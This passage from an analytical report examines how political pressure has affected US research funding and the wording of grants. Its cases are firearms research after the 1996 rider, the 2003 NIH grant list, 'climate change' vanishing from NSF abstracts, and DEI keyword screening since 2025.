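| Gurrey and colleagues | 2000–2019 | Original health studies of firearm injury | Nothing | Rose from 24 to 162 a year |
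| Gurrey and colleagues | 2000–2019 | Those studies with a declared funder | All those studies | Fell from 87.5% to 55.6% |
| Lott | 1996–2012 | Medical journal articles on firearms | Nothing | Roughly level |

These results are compatible. According to Lott, the total number of medical journal articles grew by 133% between 1996 and 2012. If the number on firearms had stayed level, their share would have fallen by 57%, which is close to Alcorn's 64%. The large rise that Gurrey and colleagues found came mostly after Alcorn's period ended, with 508 of their 812 articles appearing from 2014 onwards.

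### Did research really decline?

Lott, who heads the Crime Prevention Research Center and argues that gun ownership deters crime, told a House subcommittee in March 2019 that firearms research "never actually declined". He was right that campaigners had presented a falling share as a falling number, and that headlines about a "virtual ban" on research were exaggerated.

Lott's own figures contain a decline, though. He reports that medical journals printed 459 pages of firearms research in 1996, 753 in 2002 and 456 in 2012. He describes this as virtually no net decrease, but that compares only 1996 with 2012. From 2002 to 2012, the number of pages fell by 39%. The number of articles counted by Gurrey and colleagues also fell, from 55 in 2002–03 to 25 in 2008–09, before rising to 52 in 2012–13.

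Alcorn thinks the field would have kept growing without the rider, and its rapid growth before 1996 gives this some support. But it grew from a very small base, and no subject can increase its share of science by 18% a year for long. Even if we assume more modestly that the field would have grown in line with the rest of medicine, it lost more than half its expected output by 2012.

Lott's second argument is that federal money hardly mattered, since only 3.2% of the articles he examined from 1992 to 2013 acknowledged any. Gurrey and colleagues found federal support for 27% of the articles they examined. The two studies cover different periods and probably count different kinds of article. Lott counted 196 articles in 2014 alone, while Gurrey and colleagues found 89 in 2014 and 2015 together, after excluding editorials, commentaries and other pieces without new data. The narrower count is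 better evidence about research, because the excluded pieces rarely need a grant. If Lott included them, his federal share would be low whatever the CDC did.

His argument is stronger for the years just after 2012. Publications rose sharply in 2013 and 2014, too early for new federal grants to explain much of the increase. In Gurrey and colleagues' data, the number of articles rose by 37 between 2012–13 and 2014–15, and 22 of the additional articles had no declared funder. The Sandy Hook Elementary School shooting in December 2012 had renewed interest in gun violence, and many studies of it are cheap because they use existing public data.

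Private money also supported firearms research. The Joyce Foundation, a Chicago charity, supported more than a quarter of the funded articles that Gurrey and colleagues found. Researchers who sought funding from a foundation didn't have to change their research question or the words they used to describe it.

Article counts also don't show what the articles were about. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, examined federally funded publications from 2020 to 2022. Of those funded by health agencies, 57% dealt with suicide, compared with 7% of those funded by the NIJ. Suicides make up about 60% of American gun deaths. The rider did not apply to the NIJ, so criminologists could still find a federal funder after 1996. But if the agencies funded similar topics in earlier years, researchers studying gun suicide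 would have found the NIJ a poor substitute for the CDC.

### Permission in 2013 and 2018, money in 2020

In January 2013 Obama issued a memorandum stating that the rider did not ban research and directing the CDC and other health agencies to resume it. The CDC and NIH were by then working under the same restriction, but they responded very differently.

NIH put out its call for firearms research that year. Lott used a federal database of research projects to calculate that annual federal funding for firearms projects rose from $1.9 million in 2011–14 to $10.8 million in 2015–18, with 89% of the later money coming from NIH. Congress gave the CDC no dedicated funds, and the agency remained hesitant, according to Gurrey and colleagues. They found four articles with CDC support in 2012–13 and four in 2018–19, while the number with NIH support rose from 3 to 44.

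Both agencies had the same wording, so it cannot explain this difference. The CDC was smaller and had already lost a programme over the subject, so its officials had more reason to fear a hostile reading of "promote". An ambiguous phrase seems to deter people mainly when they expect someone to use it against them.

Congress addressed the ambiguity in March 2018. It kept the rider, but a report accompanying that year's spending bill stated that the CDC "has the authority to conduct research on the causes of gun violence". Dickey himself had called in a 2015 public letter for research to resume, and told HuffPost, "I have regrets." The 2018 text removed any reasonable doubt about the law, but Congress provided no funds with it, and the CDC had no new programme to offer researchers.

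Late in 2019, Congress approved $25 million for gun violence research in the 2020 fiscal year, split between the CDC and NIH, according to Marketplace's *Congress is funding gun violence research again for the first time* (2020). From 2020 to 2022, the CDC awarded about $49 million for research on preventing firearm injuries and NIH awarded about $100.5 million, well over its half of the dedicated funds. In the previous three years, the two agencies had about $30 million combined, according to Yale Daily News' *Study shows impact of federal funding on gun violence research*.

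*Lifting of federal funding ban tied to increase in gun violence research* (Poitras, 2024) describes a study led by Megan Ranney of the Yale School of Public Health and published in JAMA Surgery in 2024. The study found that registered clinical trials rose by 90% and publications by 86% between 2017–19 and 2020–22. Both numbers tended to be higher in years with more federal funding.

The publication figure is weak evidence that the new funding increased research. Publications had already risen by 69% between 2016–17 and 2018–19 in Gurrey and colleagues' count, and work on many papers published in 2020 and 2021 must have begun before the first new grants. Trials are better evidence because they are expensive and researchers normally register them near the start, so new funding can affect their number within a year or two.

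Of the publications that Ranney's team reviewed, 47% reported no funding. Ranney sees federal funding as "a motivator and legitimator" that encourages even researchers who receive none of it. That may be right, but the 47% figure also fits Lott's view that much of this research never needed a grant.

New funding could not quickly supply the researchers and data that the field had failed to build up. Alcorn found that only about a dozen researchers were publishing actively in any given year, and that the rebound of 2013–14 had not noticeably increased their number. Alice Chen of Doctors for America, a physicians' group, told HuffPost that young scientists do not choose a field that has no funding. The long gap also left researchers with a "disordered and highly segmented" collection of data, a phrase quoted in *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* (2025). NIH has since paid for training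 programmes, but a doctoral student who started in 2020 may only now be ready to lead a project.

### The funding since 2025

In spring 2025 the Trump administration made the CDC lay off more than 2,400 employees. The agency's Division of Violence Prevention lost an estimated three-quarters of its staff, CALO News reported, citing the news site The Trace. Dozens of people in the unit that runs the CDC's database of injuries and gun deaths also lost their jobs. The administration proposed to eliminate the CDC's Injury Center, which funds firearms research, and the president's budget office froze that year's money for the research until 20 August, according to *Senate and House committees reject plan to eliminate CDC Injury Center* (2025).

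Congress has so far kept funding firearms research. The House Appropriations Committee's bill for fiscal year 2026 contained no money for it, according to *House Republicans defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2025) by Giffords, a gun-control group. The Senate committee wanted to keep the funding, and the final budget again included $25 million, half for the CDC and half for NIH, according to the American Public Health Association (APHA). In June 2026, the House committee advanced a bill that would remove the whole sum for fiscal year 2027 (Giffords, *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs*, 2026).

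None of these measures depends on the meaning of "advocate or promote", which Congress clarified in 2018. That clarification has not protected the CDC's staff or budget. Before 2020, permission without money also did little for research at the CDC. Because Congress changed the wording and the funding together in 1996, we cannot tell from the firearms record how much effect the wording had alone. Cases in which funding stayed the same are better evidence of that effect. The timing is clearer, since Congress ended the CDC's programme in a single budget and took more than twenty years to pay for a new one.

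## What did NIH-funded health researchers do when their topics were attacked in 2003?

After members of Congress attacked a group of NIH-funded researchers in 2003, many of the researchers changed their grant applications and some changed their research, even though NIH kept funding them and made no new rule about their subjects or vocabulary. In the firearms case, by contrast, Congress changed the wording and took away the money in the same budget.

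### How the list reached NIH

In early 2003, House Republicans complained about NIH grants for research on sex. The Washington Times (2003) reported that 20 of them had signed a letter about a $147,000 study in which women watched pornography while instruments measured their responses. In July, Patrick Toomey, a Republican from Pennsylvania, proposed cancelling five grants. Four funded studies of sexual behaviour: one of Asian sex workers in San Francisco, one of older men, one of transgender Native Americans, and one of whether people's moods lead them to take sexual risks. The fifth funded a study of people and pandas in a Chinese nature reserve.

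Toomey argued that the money should go to "very real diseases" and that Congress had a duty to correct an agency's mistakes, according to Genome Biology's *Politicizing research or responsible oversight?* (2003). Ralph Regula, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee that handled NIH's budget, warned that managing individual grants would "put a chill on medical research". The House rejected Toomey's amendment 212 to 210, then passed a bill to raise NIH's budget by 2.5%.

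At a hearing in October, Republicans asked NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of ten grants, including Toomey's five. NIH asked the House Energy and Commerce Committee for the list of ten, but a committee staffer sent the wrong document, which named more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Most of the grants were for work on sexual behaviour, drug use and other subjects related to HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobby group, later said it had written the longer list. Some of the grants on it had already ended, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *NIH Research Under Scrutiny*.

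Republicans apologised for the mistake and asked NIH to ignore the list, but Zerhouni ordered a review anyway. California Healthline's *NIH Director Elias Zerhouni Defends Sexual Health-Related Studies in Letter to Lawmakers* reports that his staff examined about 190 studies to decide whether each was relevant to public health, used sound and ethical methods, had been properly reviewed, and received a reasonable sum given how much illness sexually related diseases cause. NIH also called many researchers on the list and asked them to justify their work, as Henry Waxman and other members of the House Committee on Government Reform (2004) complained in a letter to the health secretary.

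In January 2004 Zerhouni defended the research in a letter to Congress, and NIH cancelled none of the grants. He also promised discussions to ensure that such research was "better presented to the public". Applicants could have read that as a promise to explain the work or as a hint to describe it differently.

### Advice from programme officers

Some NIH programme officers were already giving that hint before the list existed. Six months earlier, The New York Times' *Certain Words Can Trip Up AIDS Grants, Scientists Say* (2003) reported that officials had advised researchers to keep phrases like "sex workers" and "needle exchange" out of their applications. One programme officer told a University of California researcher to "cleanse" an abstract of words like "gay" and "transgender". The researcher was planning a study of gay men and HIV testing, and found it hard to write an abstract without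 mentioning them.

An unnamed NIH official told the newspaper that programme officers gave this advice in meetings and by phone, and that nobody would find it in writing. The official said NIH had long advised researchers to avoid controversial phrases, but that scrutiny had become much more intense under President George W. Bush.

The advice had a practical basis because NIH published the titles and abstracts of its grants in a searchable database called CRISP. Congressional staff often searched it for topics that worried the politicians they worked for. Most of the listed researchers later assumed that the coalition had found them with a keyword search of CRISP. The phrase "sex workers" therefore worked much like a flagged word, even though NIH had no official list of flagged words and the people searching were outside the agency.

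Officials denied that any of this was policy. A spokesman for the health department said in 2003 that it did not screen applications for politically delicate content. Five years later, in Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?*, NIH's acting director, Raynard Kington, said of applicants, "We have not encouraged them to change their wording." That is hard to reconcile with the accounts of the researchers and of NIH's own unnamed official. Perhaps the agency's leaders did not encourage applicants to change their wording, but programme officers did so on the phone.

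The officers were probably trying to protect the research. Joanna Kempner, a sociologist who studied the episode, told Scientific American that they also encouraged scientists to apply for grants on controversial topics, though some scientists did not believe them. NIH now recommends plain language in titles and abstracts, partly to help it tell Congress and the public about the work it funds, so an applicant who followed that advice would have to use the term "sex workers" for a study of sex workers.

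Disguising a topic could also backfire. The organiser of one conference that Republicans criticised had changed "sexual psychophysiology" to "reproductive psychophysiology" in the public abstract. Critics compared the abstract with the original application and circulated a version that restored the deleted words.

### Kempner's interviews and survey

For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner began asking the researchers two years after the hearing how they had responded. She first interviewed 30 of them by phone, for about an hour each, and used their answers to write a survey. The interviewees included eight of the ten whose grants politicians had named in Congress. She grouped the researchers on the coalition's list by seniority and type of employer, then chose the other interviewees at random from each group. Her main question was "How did this controversy change the way that you did research?"

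In 2006 she sent the survey to all 162 researchers whose grants had come under attack, and 82 of them (51%) completed it. The table gives their main responses, some of which overlap.

| What researchers reported | Share of the 82 | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from later titles and abstracts | 51% | Relabelling |
| Became more likely to seek money outside NIH | 25% | Change of funder |
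| Dropped a study or chose not to renew it | 17% | Abandonment of a project |
| Reframed a study to make it less sensitive | 7% | Often a topic shift |
| Changed job, country or career | 5% (four people) | Varied |

The deleted words included "gay", "AIDS", "bathhouses" and "harm-reduction". One researcher explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Most of the researchers considered such changes cosmetic and said that programme officers often recommended them. A few said that officers' suggestions had gone further, and one said that following the advice would have meant "doing a different project".

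A researcher who had planned to study single people with minority sexual preferences switched to sexual health in married heterosexual couples. That is a topic shift, because studying the couples would not answer the original question. Others added abstinence to their studies, including one who said it had "been shown to not work". They may still have been able to answer their original question, but with less time and money.

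The 17% who dropped studies are the best evidence that the episode affected science and not just its vocabulary. Researchers avoided topics such as abortion, emergency contraception, condom use and childhood sexual abuse. Not every dropped study was abandoned permanently. One team had a proposal on men who have sex with men that reviewers had already read and that needed only revision, but the team "kind of sat on that" and decided to pursue it later.

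Of the four people who changed their careers, two took research jobs with guaranteed salaries that no longer depended on grants. The third left the country and continued the research abroad, and the fourth left academic research.

Kempner writes in her summary that about 10% of the group became more committed to finishing and publicising their research, but in her detailed results, 10% is the share who felt pride when they learned that they were on the list. Another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Several called being on the list a "badge of honor". Even the researchers who said that their commitment had grown reported censoring themselves, sometimes in their applications.

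By the time of the survey, all but eight of the 82 researchers had sent NIH another proposal. Interviewees said only federal grants were large enough for the projects they wanted to do. Although 71% agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, only 34% thought it had made NIH less likely to fund them personally. Kempner's explanation is that they expected self-censorship to protect them. NIH had also just defended their grants, which gave them another good reason for confidence.

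### How much did the controversy cause?

Kempner's results are valuable because the usual explanations for such changes do not apply. Researchers who stopped studying guns after 1996 may have run out of money, but those on the 2003 list kept their grants, and NIH's director supported their work in an official letter. If they changed course because of the controversy, they did so because they feared losing funding later. That fear was reasonable, since the five grants had survived by two votes in July.

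The evidence that the controversy caused the changes is weaker, and Kempner acknowledges that her study cannot establish cause. She asked researchers to remember decisions from two or three years earlier, and in her main interview question she assumed that the controversy had changed something. Someone who had dropped a study after poor reviews might have preferred to blame politicians. She counted a change as self-censorship only if the researcher attributed it to the controversy. This criterion excludes ordinary changes of interest, but it depends on researchers understanding their own motives.

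She also had no comparison group. Scientists often drop projects and reword proposals for other reasons, especially when NIH approves only about one application in five, as Kington said it did in 2008. For example, applicants routinely mention cancer in proposals that have little to do with it. To find out how much the controversy added to these changes, someone would have to ask similar researchers who were not on the list how many studies they had dropped over the same period.

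Colleagues in the same field would make an imperfect comparison group, because they had also heard about the list. For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2011), Kempner, Merz and Bosk interviewed 41 academics from many fields in 2002 and 2003, and found that stories of past controversies help scientists decide which questions to avoid. If HIV researchers who were not on the list also became more cautious, comparing against them would understate the effect. Diabetes researchers might be a better choice, since they faced the same competition for grants but had little reason to fear a keyword search.

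The timing is another difficulty, because programme officers were already advising researchers to remove words in April 2003, before Toomey's amendment and the list. Some of the 51% may have started removing words then, or years earlier, and later associated the habit with the episode they remembered best.

It is also unclear how well the 82 respondents represent the whole group. Three people declined because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, and the most frightened researchers may have stayed away for the same reason, but people with a grievance may have been keener to answer. Even if none of the 80 who did not respond had changed anything, about 26% of the 162 would have removed words and about 9% would have dropped studies. These minimum figures still depend on honest and accurate answers, but they show that the low response rate alone cannot account for the results.

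Kempner surveyed only established scientists who led their own NIH grants, so her data would not include a doctoral student who read about the list in 2003 and chose another subject. She found no sign that seniority or job security affected who censored themselves, but 82 people are too few to rule out an effect.

### Why keyword counts stopped working

Kempner points out that counting the grants on sexual behaviour in CRISP before and after 2003 would be an unreliable check on her results, because the researchers had removed the words that people would search for.

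A keyword search cannot distinguish researchers who dropped a topic from those who renamed it. Suppose NIH funds 100 projects on sex workers in one year and a search finds only 50 three years later. Half of the researchers may have abandoned the subject, or all 100 may be continuing, with half of them now writing "women at risk". Kington said in 2008 that NIH's support for research on AIDS, sex, drugs and mental health had not changed. He may have been right, but a keyword search could not have confirmed it.

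Congress had the same problem. Toomey wanted closer oversight of how NIH spent public money, but researchers responded to the pressure by making their grants harder to find and understand. Some researchers complained that they also had trouble finding the newest work in their field. Alfred Sommer, dean of the public health school at Johns Hopkins, feared in 2003 that vague language would make the research vaguer. "Your mind starts to get cloudy and the science gets cloudy," he told the New York Times.

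One way round the problem is to use records that researchers did not write for the funder. A clinical trial's registration states whom the trial will enrol. A librarian who indexes a paper on condom use in brothels will probably file it under sex work, even if the grant's abstract mentions only "women at risk". Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, used such records to identify projects that kept their funding after NIH's 2025 reviews but disappeared from the agency's count of minority health research. The method works only for projects that have produced a trial or indexed papers, so it cannot detect studies that researchers decided not to propose.

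## When "climate change" disappears from grant abstracts, does the research disappear too?

Kempner's warning that keyword counts don't show whether research was dropped or renamed also applies to climate science. Two news organisations counted the NSF awards that mention "climate change", and both found steep falls under President Trump, first in 2017 and then in 2025. NSF's total number of awards fell much less. Some scientists say they kept their research and dropped only the phrase.

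### NPR's count for 2017

NPR (2017) searched the titles and public summaries of NSF awards. The number containing "climate change" had been declining for years, then dropped sharply in 2017. The Daily Free Press, Boston University's student newspaper, put that drop at 40%. "Extreme weather" and "environmental change" became slightly more common, and NPR suggested that some scientists were describing the same topics in different words.

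Four climate researchers told NPR that in the past year they had removed "climate change" from a proposal or summary, or had advised students who did. All four asked for anonymity because they feared for their future funding. Other scientists said that NSF programme officers had encouraged them to leave the phrase out of the public summaries of approved projects. William Easterling, NSF's head of geosciences, had said publicly that the agency wanted to "poke the bear" as little as necessary while standing by its principles. Several scientists gave his remark as one reason for their caution. Even those who avoided the phrase had seen no sign of politicians interfering in NSF's choice of projects.

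NSF's geosciences directorate took an average of 6.5 to 7.9 months to decide on a proposal in the 2010s, according to the American Geosciences Institute. Most of the awards it made in early 2017 therefore came from proposals scientists wrote before Trump won the November 2016 election. If politics explains why "climate change" is missing from the abstracts of those awards, scientists or NSF staff probably removed the phrase after NSF had chosen the projects, in which case the research survived.

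The Daily Caller News Foundation's *NPR Exaggerates Data To Show Scientists Are Self-Censoring For Fear Of Trump* objects that the decline began under President Obama. The number of awards with the phrase fell from 783 in 2009 to 520 in 2016, including a drop of about 40% between 2010 and 2012. The article also reports that the substitute terms became less common in 2017. The "slight increase" in these terms that NPR reported may describe a longer period, but if the critics read the data correctly, a switch to those particular terms cannot explain the drop in 2017.

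The objection is right about when the decline began. Stimulus money had raised NSF's output in 2009, but this temporary boost explains only part of the fall under Obama. Research grants of all kinds fell by 12% from 2009 to 2016, according to the National Science Board's *NIH and NSF research grant applications and funding success rates* (2018), while awards with the phrase fell by 34%. The drop from 2010 to 2012 also shows that use of the phrase could decline very quickly without Trump in office. Republicans won the House in November 2010, so politics may have played a part then too.

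Still, the decline in 2017 was unusually fast. A 40% fall from 520 was a loss of about 208 awards in one year, compared with 263 over the previous seven years. NSF made 11,456 new awards in fiscal year 2017, only 4% fewer than the year before, according to its *Funding and Support Descriptions*, so something specific to climate research or its vocabulary must explain most of the drop.

The Daily Caller News Foundation also wrote that grants "about climate change" had fallen by 40%, but NPR had counted grants by phrase, not by subject. NSF does track its spending by subject. NSF's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* put the agency's spending on global change research at $299 million in fiscal year 2015, and a later edition put it at $331 million in 2016. For 2018, NSF requested $264 million, 20% less than in 2016. Climate scientists therefore had good reason to expect less money,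 however they described their work.

### The request to Jennifer Bowen

In August 2017 the ecologist Jennifer Bowen of Northeastern University won an Energy Department grant to study carbon in salt marshes. The day after the department announced the award, a project coordinator at its Pacific Northwest National Laboratory asked her by email to remove "words such as 'global warming' or 'climate change'" from the abstract. The coordinator cited "the President's budget language restrictions", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Energy Agency Asked Scientists to Scrub References to Climate Change*. Scott Saleska, an ecologist in Arizona who studies permafrost, received a similar request the same day.

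The department denied that it had banned the term department-wide, and NPR could not tell which restrictions the email meant. Trump's budget proposal had called for the "elimination of climate change initiatives" at the department. Jonathan Sanderman, Bowen's partner on the project, guessed that laboratory staff were going through new awards to protect them from cuts. If so, they acted much like the NIH programme officers of 2003, but gave their advice in writing.

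Bowen sent a new version and wrote, "I redacted the offensive clause." Sanderman told a reporter that the team would do "the exact same work", according to InsideClimate News' *Energy Dept. Asks Scientists to Remove ‘Climate Change’ from Grant Proposal*. The original abstract, in EMSL's *Combining high resolution organic matter characterization and microbial meta-omics*, supports this. The team wanted to know whether nitrate lets microbes break down carbon that has lain in the marsh for up to 3,000 years. "Climate change" appears once, in a clause about what might happen if the carbon escapes as carbon dioxide. Removing that clause relabelled the research without changing the question the experiment would answer.

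The project ended in 2019, and the laboratory's page for it still has the clause that Bowen removed. A keyword search of those pages would therefore find the phrase but miss its removal. A search can also wrongly suggest avoidance. The Joint Genome Institute's *Nitrate in Coastal Waters*, about a later project of Bowen's in the same marshes, calls nutrients a "global change driver", which could be mistaken for a euphemism. Bowen's 2017 abstract already contained the term alongside "climate change".

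Avoiding terms like "climate change" does not always protect the work they describe. In March 2017, staff at the Energy Department's international climate office were told not to use "climate change", "emissions reduction" or "Paris Agreement", according to a Politico report cited by InsideClimate News. The office closed that June.

### Grist's count for 2025

In 2026 the environmental news site Grist repeated the exercise and found a much larger fall. The number of NSF awards with "climate change" in the title or abstract fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, while "extreme weather" became more common. Grist puts the drop at 77%, but a fall from 889 to 148 is 83%. The 77% may be the change since 2021, the baseline year of one of Grist's charts, which would imply about 640 awards that year.

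NSF also made far fewer awards overall. It made about 8,650 in fiscal year 2025, the fewest since 1985, according to calculations from NSF's records in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (Ross, 2026). The average for 2021–24 was about 11,380, according to *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026). If awards with the phrase had fallen by the same 24%, about 675 of the 889 would have remained, so the overall decline explains a little over a quarter of the fall in those awards.

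Grist attributes the rest to NSF approving fewer grants related to climate change and to applicants avoiding the phrase. Trent Ford, the state climatologist of Illinois, now writes "weather extremes" or "weather variability" in proposals and has seen grants that are "obviously studying the impacts of climate change" approved without the phrase. His account is good evidence that relabelling happens and sometimes works, but it gives little indication of how often, since he knows only some of the applicants.

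There is also clear evidence of lost research. Hiar (2025) reported that by May 2025 the administration had pulled funding from at least 60 climate-related NSF projects. The fall Grist reported probably leaves out most of these losses, because cancelling an old grant does not change the number of new ones.

The 2023 figure may overstate the amount of climate research. NPR's data imply that about 312 awards used the phrase in 2017, so the number nearly tripled in six years if the two counts are comparable. Some of that growth was probably new climate research, but applicants under President Biden also had a reason to add the phrase. A scientist at the Agriculture Department's research service told Grist that a project on growing plants without soil carried a climate label only to "satisfy the previous Biden administration". Officials under Trump eliminated projects with that label, including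 this one. Part of the fall since 2023 may therefore be the removal of a phrase that never described the research well.

A count for 2026 will be even harder to interpret. According to Agarwal, NSF had made only 2,179 awards in the fiscal year by 5 July, compared with an average of 5,865 by that date in 2021–24. With so few awards, most terms will appear in fewer NSF abstracts, even if researchers don't change their wording.

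### How to split a fall into its parts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 teams have grants from one agency, every abstract mentions "climate change", and all the grants end in the same year. No new teams enter the field. A year later, a journalist searches the agency's new awards, finds the phrase in only 40, and reports a 60% fall. A researcher then reads the new awards in full, contacts all 100 teams, and finds out what happened to each.

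| Outcome | Teams (invented) | Data needed | Do the NPR and Grist counts have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New award with the phrase | 40 | Titles and abstracts | Yes |
| Relabelling: new award, same question, no phrase | 25 | Methods and later papers | No, only counts of some substitute terms |
| Topic shift: new award, different question | 10 | Each team's earlier and later projects | No |
| No new award | 25 | Declined proposals, and interviews with teams that did not apply | No |

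Use of the phrase fell by 60%, but awards on the subject fell by only 35%, from 100 to 65. If 55 teams had relabelled their work and 5 had lost their funding, the journalist would have reported the same 60% drop, even though awards on the subject had fallen by only 5%.

Budget cuts could explain some of the 25 teams without a new award. If the agency made 20% fewer awards across all fields to save money, about 20 of the 100 teams would have lost out whatever words they used, leaving about 5 losses to explain. This estimate requires only the total number of awards, which is public for NSF. Testing whether reviewers turned down climate proposals more often than others would require the declined proposals, which NSF does not publish.

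Estimating relabelling from the rise in substitute terms, as NPR and Grist both do to some extent, is unreliable because there are too many substitutes. Scientists at the Agriculture Department also switched to "elevated temperatures" and "soil health", and Austin Becker, who studies ports at the University of Rhode Island, replaced "climate" with "coastal resilience". An author can also relabel a project without adding a substitute. If an abstract already contains both "climate change" and "extreme weather", deleting the first phrase relabels the project but does not raise the count for the second.

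Following the same scientists over time would be more reliable. The Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* reports that Leif Rasmussen of DeepAudit, who counted diversity language in NSF grants, plans to do this. BMJ Group reported a 25% fall in diversity language in NIH grants, which needs the same check.

### What relabelling costs when the work continues

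Relabelling a project may help save it, but other people use the phrase "climate change" to find the research. Michael Dietze, a climate scientist at Boston University, told NPR that programme officers who discussed the phrase with him were "genuinely trying to protect U.S. science". For Ford, a grant can decide whether a graduate student gets paid, which is a strong reason to drop the phrase.

Burrage, Goldstein and Carter (2023), in *Disciplinary and institutional diversity of federally funded academic research on climate solutions*, studied which universities get federal money for this research. They searched six agencies' grant records for "climate change", "clean energy" and "energy efficiency", supplemented the search with the Energy Department's own categories, and identified $1.42 billion in grants from fiscal years 2019 and 2020. They acknowledge that they probably missed many relevant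 grants that didn't use those phrases. They found none from NASA or the Environmental Protection Agency, though they had included both agencies because they knew they funded climate-related research. Becker and others were already avoiding the term "climate change" in those years, during Trump's first term, so researchers may have relabelled some of the missing grants.

Governments can lose track of their own research in the same way. NIH uses software to sort projects into spending categories by their text, which helps explain why funded projects disappeared from the minority health count that Xie and colleagues studied. Among continuing projects, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category from 2024 to 2025, compared with 15.7% of those whose new summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. An official who relied on the category totals would conclude that NIH had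 cut more of this research than it had.

Scientists also find one another through shared terms. Climate research brings together ecologists, engineers, economists and others who may have little else in common. Dietze fears that if each group picks its own euphemism, "we lose that community". The public loses some information too. A farmer who reads that a project studies "weather variability" may not realise that the scientists expect the changes to continue. New labels can also outlast their purpose. Becker adopted "coastal resilience" during Trump's first term and has used it ever since, including under Biden.

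Changing the wording can also change the research question. Ethan Roberts, a union president at an Agriculture Department laboratory in Illinois, told Grist that colleagues who study weather and soybean disease used to write that certain conditions cause a disease to behave in some way. They now write that the disease behaves that way under those conditions, which Roberts calls "just changing the focus".

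For some experiments that is accurate. A team that grows infected soybeans at two temperatures will get the same data under either description. But suppose the team had also planned to test whether thirty years of warming explain the disease's spread across Illinois. That takes long climate records and a comparison with other possible causes, such as new crop varieties. If the proposal is about "the disease itself", the team has no reason to include this work and reviewers have no reason to notice that it is missing. Leaving it out is a topic shift, even if everyone involved thinks of the change as relabelling.

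## What has screening grants for flagged words done since 2025?

Since early 2025, NSF and NIH have searched the text of their grants for flagged words, mostly related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and have withheld or withdrawn money as a result. Some projects lost their grants, while others kept them after someone edited the description. Those edits have distorted NIH's figures for what it funds.

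### The Senate keyword list

In October 2024, staff working for Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a report concluding that 3,483 NSF grants, worth over $2.05 billion, had promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist perspectives". They had written a program to search for 699 keywords and phrases, which they took partly from the grants' own descriptions and partly from two existing glossaries of DEI terms. Some of the keywords, such as "white supremacy", rarely appear outside discussions of race, but others are everyday words like "female", "status", "barrier" and "historically". "Biases" is also a technical term in statistics and machine learning.

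| Step | Grants left |
|---|---|
| NSF grants awarded from January 2021 to April 2024 | 32,198 |
| Keep those with at least one keyword | 29,099 |
| Drop those with only one | 25,981 |
| Keep those that match a second filter for context, such as "cultural bias" and not just "cultural" and "bias" | 12,295 |
| Drop those with only one keyword left | 6,580 |
| Drop other meanings, such as the diversity of black holes | 3,514 |
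| Read 1,461 descriptions one by one and drop 31 | 3,483 |

The keywords alone matched 90% of the grants, so later filters did nearly all the selecting. The staff individually read fewer than half of the grants on the final list.

The list included research on safer self-driving vehicles and on proteins that malfunction in cancer, according to Michigan Public's *Sen. Ted Cruz's list of 'woke' science includes self-driving cars* (2025). It also included a grant that physicist Corinne Brevik had used to help schoolchildren broadcast a solar eclipse. House Science Committee Democrats (2025) concluded that most of the grants were listed because of their "broader impacts" text, which the law requires in every NSF proposal and which may cover efforts to bring more women into science. Many applicants had therefore used the keywords while following NSF's instructions.

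Cruz's staff were right that some of the grants were openly about diversity. One paid $323,684 to "transform engineering classrooms towards racial equity". Such language had also become more common. Xie and colleagues found that the share of new NIH awards containing at least one of 235 terms NIH later screened for rose from 6.4% in fiscal year 2015 to 15.8% in 2024. The share also rose over time among awards to the same lead scientists, which suggests that many had changed how they wrote more than what they studied.

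### NSF's review and terminations

In his first days back in office, President Trump signed orders against DEI programmes and "gender ideology". By early February 2025, NSF staff were searching active grants for some of the terms on the Cruz list. Two NSF officials told NPR (2025) that the search initially flagged about 20% of grants.

A person then had to review each flagged grant. In *Here are the words putting science in the crosshairs of Trump's orders*, Johnson, Dance and Achenbach describe an internal document with instructions to judge each word in context. "Accessibility" was a problem if it concerned DEI but not if it concerned data. Mentioning people's socioeconomic status counted against a grant, but mentioning rural communities did not. Staff who decided a grant complied with the orders had to write a justification. If they decided it did not, NSF could ask for changes or end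 all or part of the grant.

Reading the flagged words in context did not resolve every case. Darby Saxbe, who studies how fatherhood changes men's brains, had used "diverse" and "underrepresented" in her NSF proposal because she wanted to study more than the affluent white fathers who live near a university. She could delete the words and still recruit the same men, which would be relabelling, but if she recruited only the fathers nearest the campus, her results might no longer apply to fathers in general.

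NSF said in February that it could not stop paying for active awards solely because they might conflict with the orders. By 21 April it had cancelled more than 400 active awards, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). NSF gave Casey Fiesler, a researcher who lost an award, no clear reason. She guessed that the word "misinformation" in her abstract had something to do with it.

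Court documents filed in July 2026 support that kind of guess. Higher Ed Dive reported that, in a lawsuit brought by University of California researchers, NSF said it took its search terms directly from the Cruz report and also used terms related to misinformation. NSF said it chose which grants to cancel by "general criteria" and did not assess each one. This seems inconsistent with the careful reading that staff were ordered to do in February. Perhaps the officials who cancelled the grants ignored the staff's judgements, or perhaps the staff never finished. NSF did not say which words led it to cancel each grant, so nobody can work out how many would have survived with different wording.

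The share of new NSF education and training awards containing DEI terms fell from over 50% in 2018–24 to below 15%, according to the Washington Free Beacon. The drop could reflect relabelling, NSF choosing different projects, or education researchers deciding not to apply.

### NIH's screening rules

NIH gave researchers more chances to edit. Its guidance of 4 March 2025 told programme officials to sort awards by how closely they related to DEI before releasing the next year's money. If an award did not support DEI activities but contained "language related to DEI", officials were to ask for a revised version without it. Some NIH programme officers had suggested similar edits by phone in 2003, but the 2025 guidance made them a written requirement.

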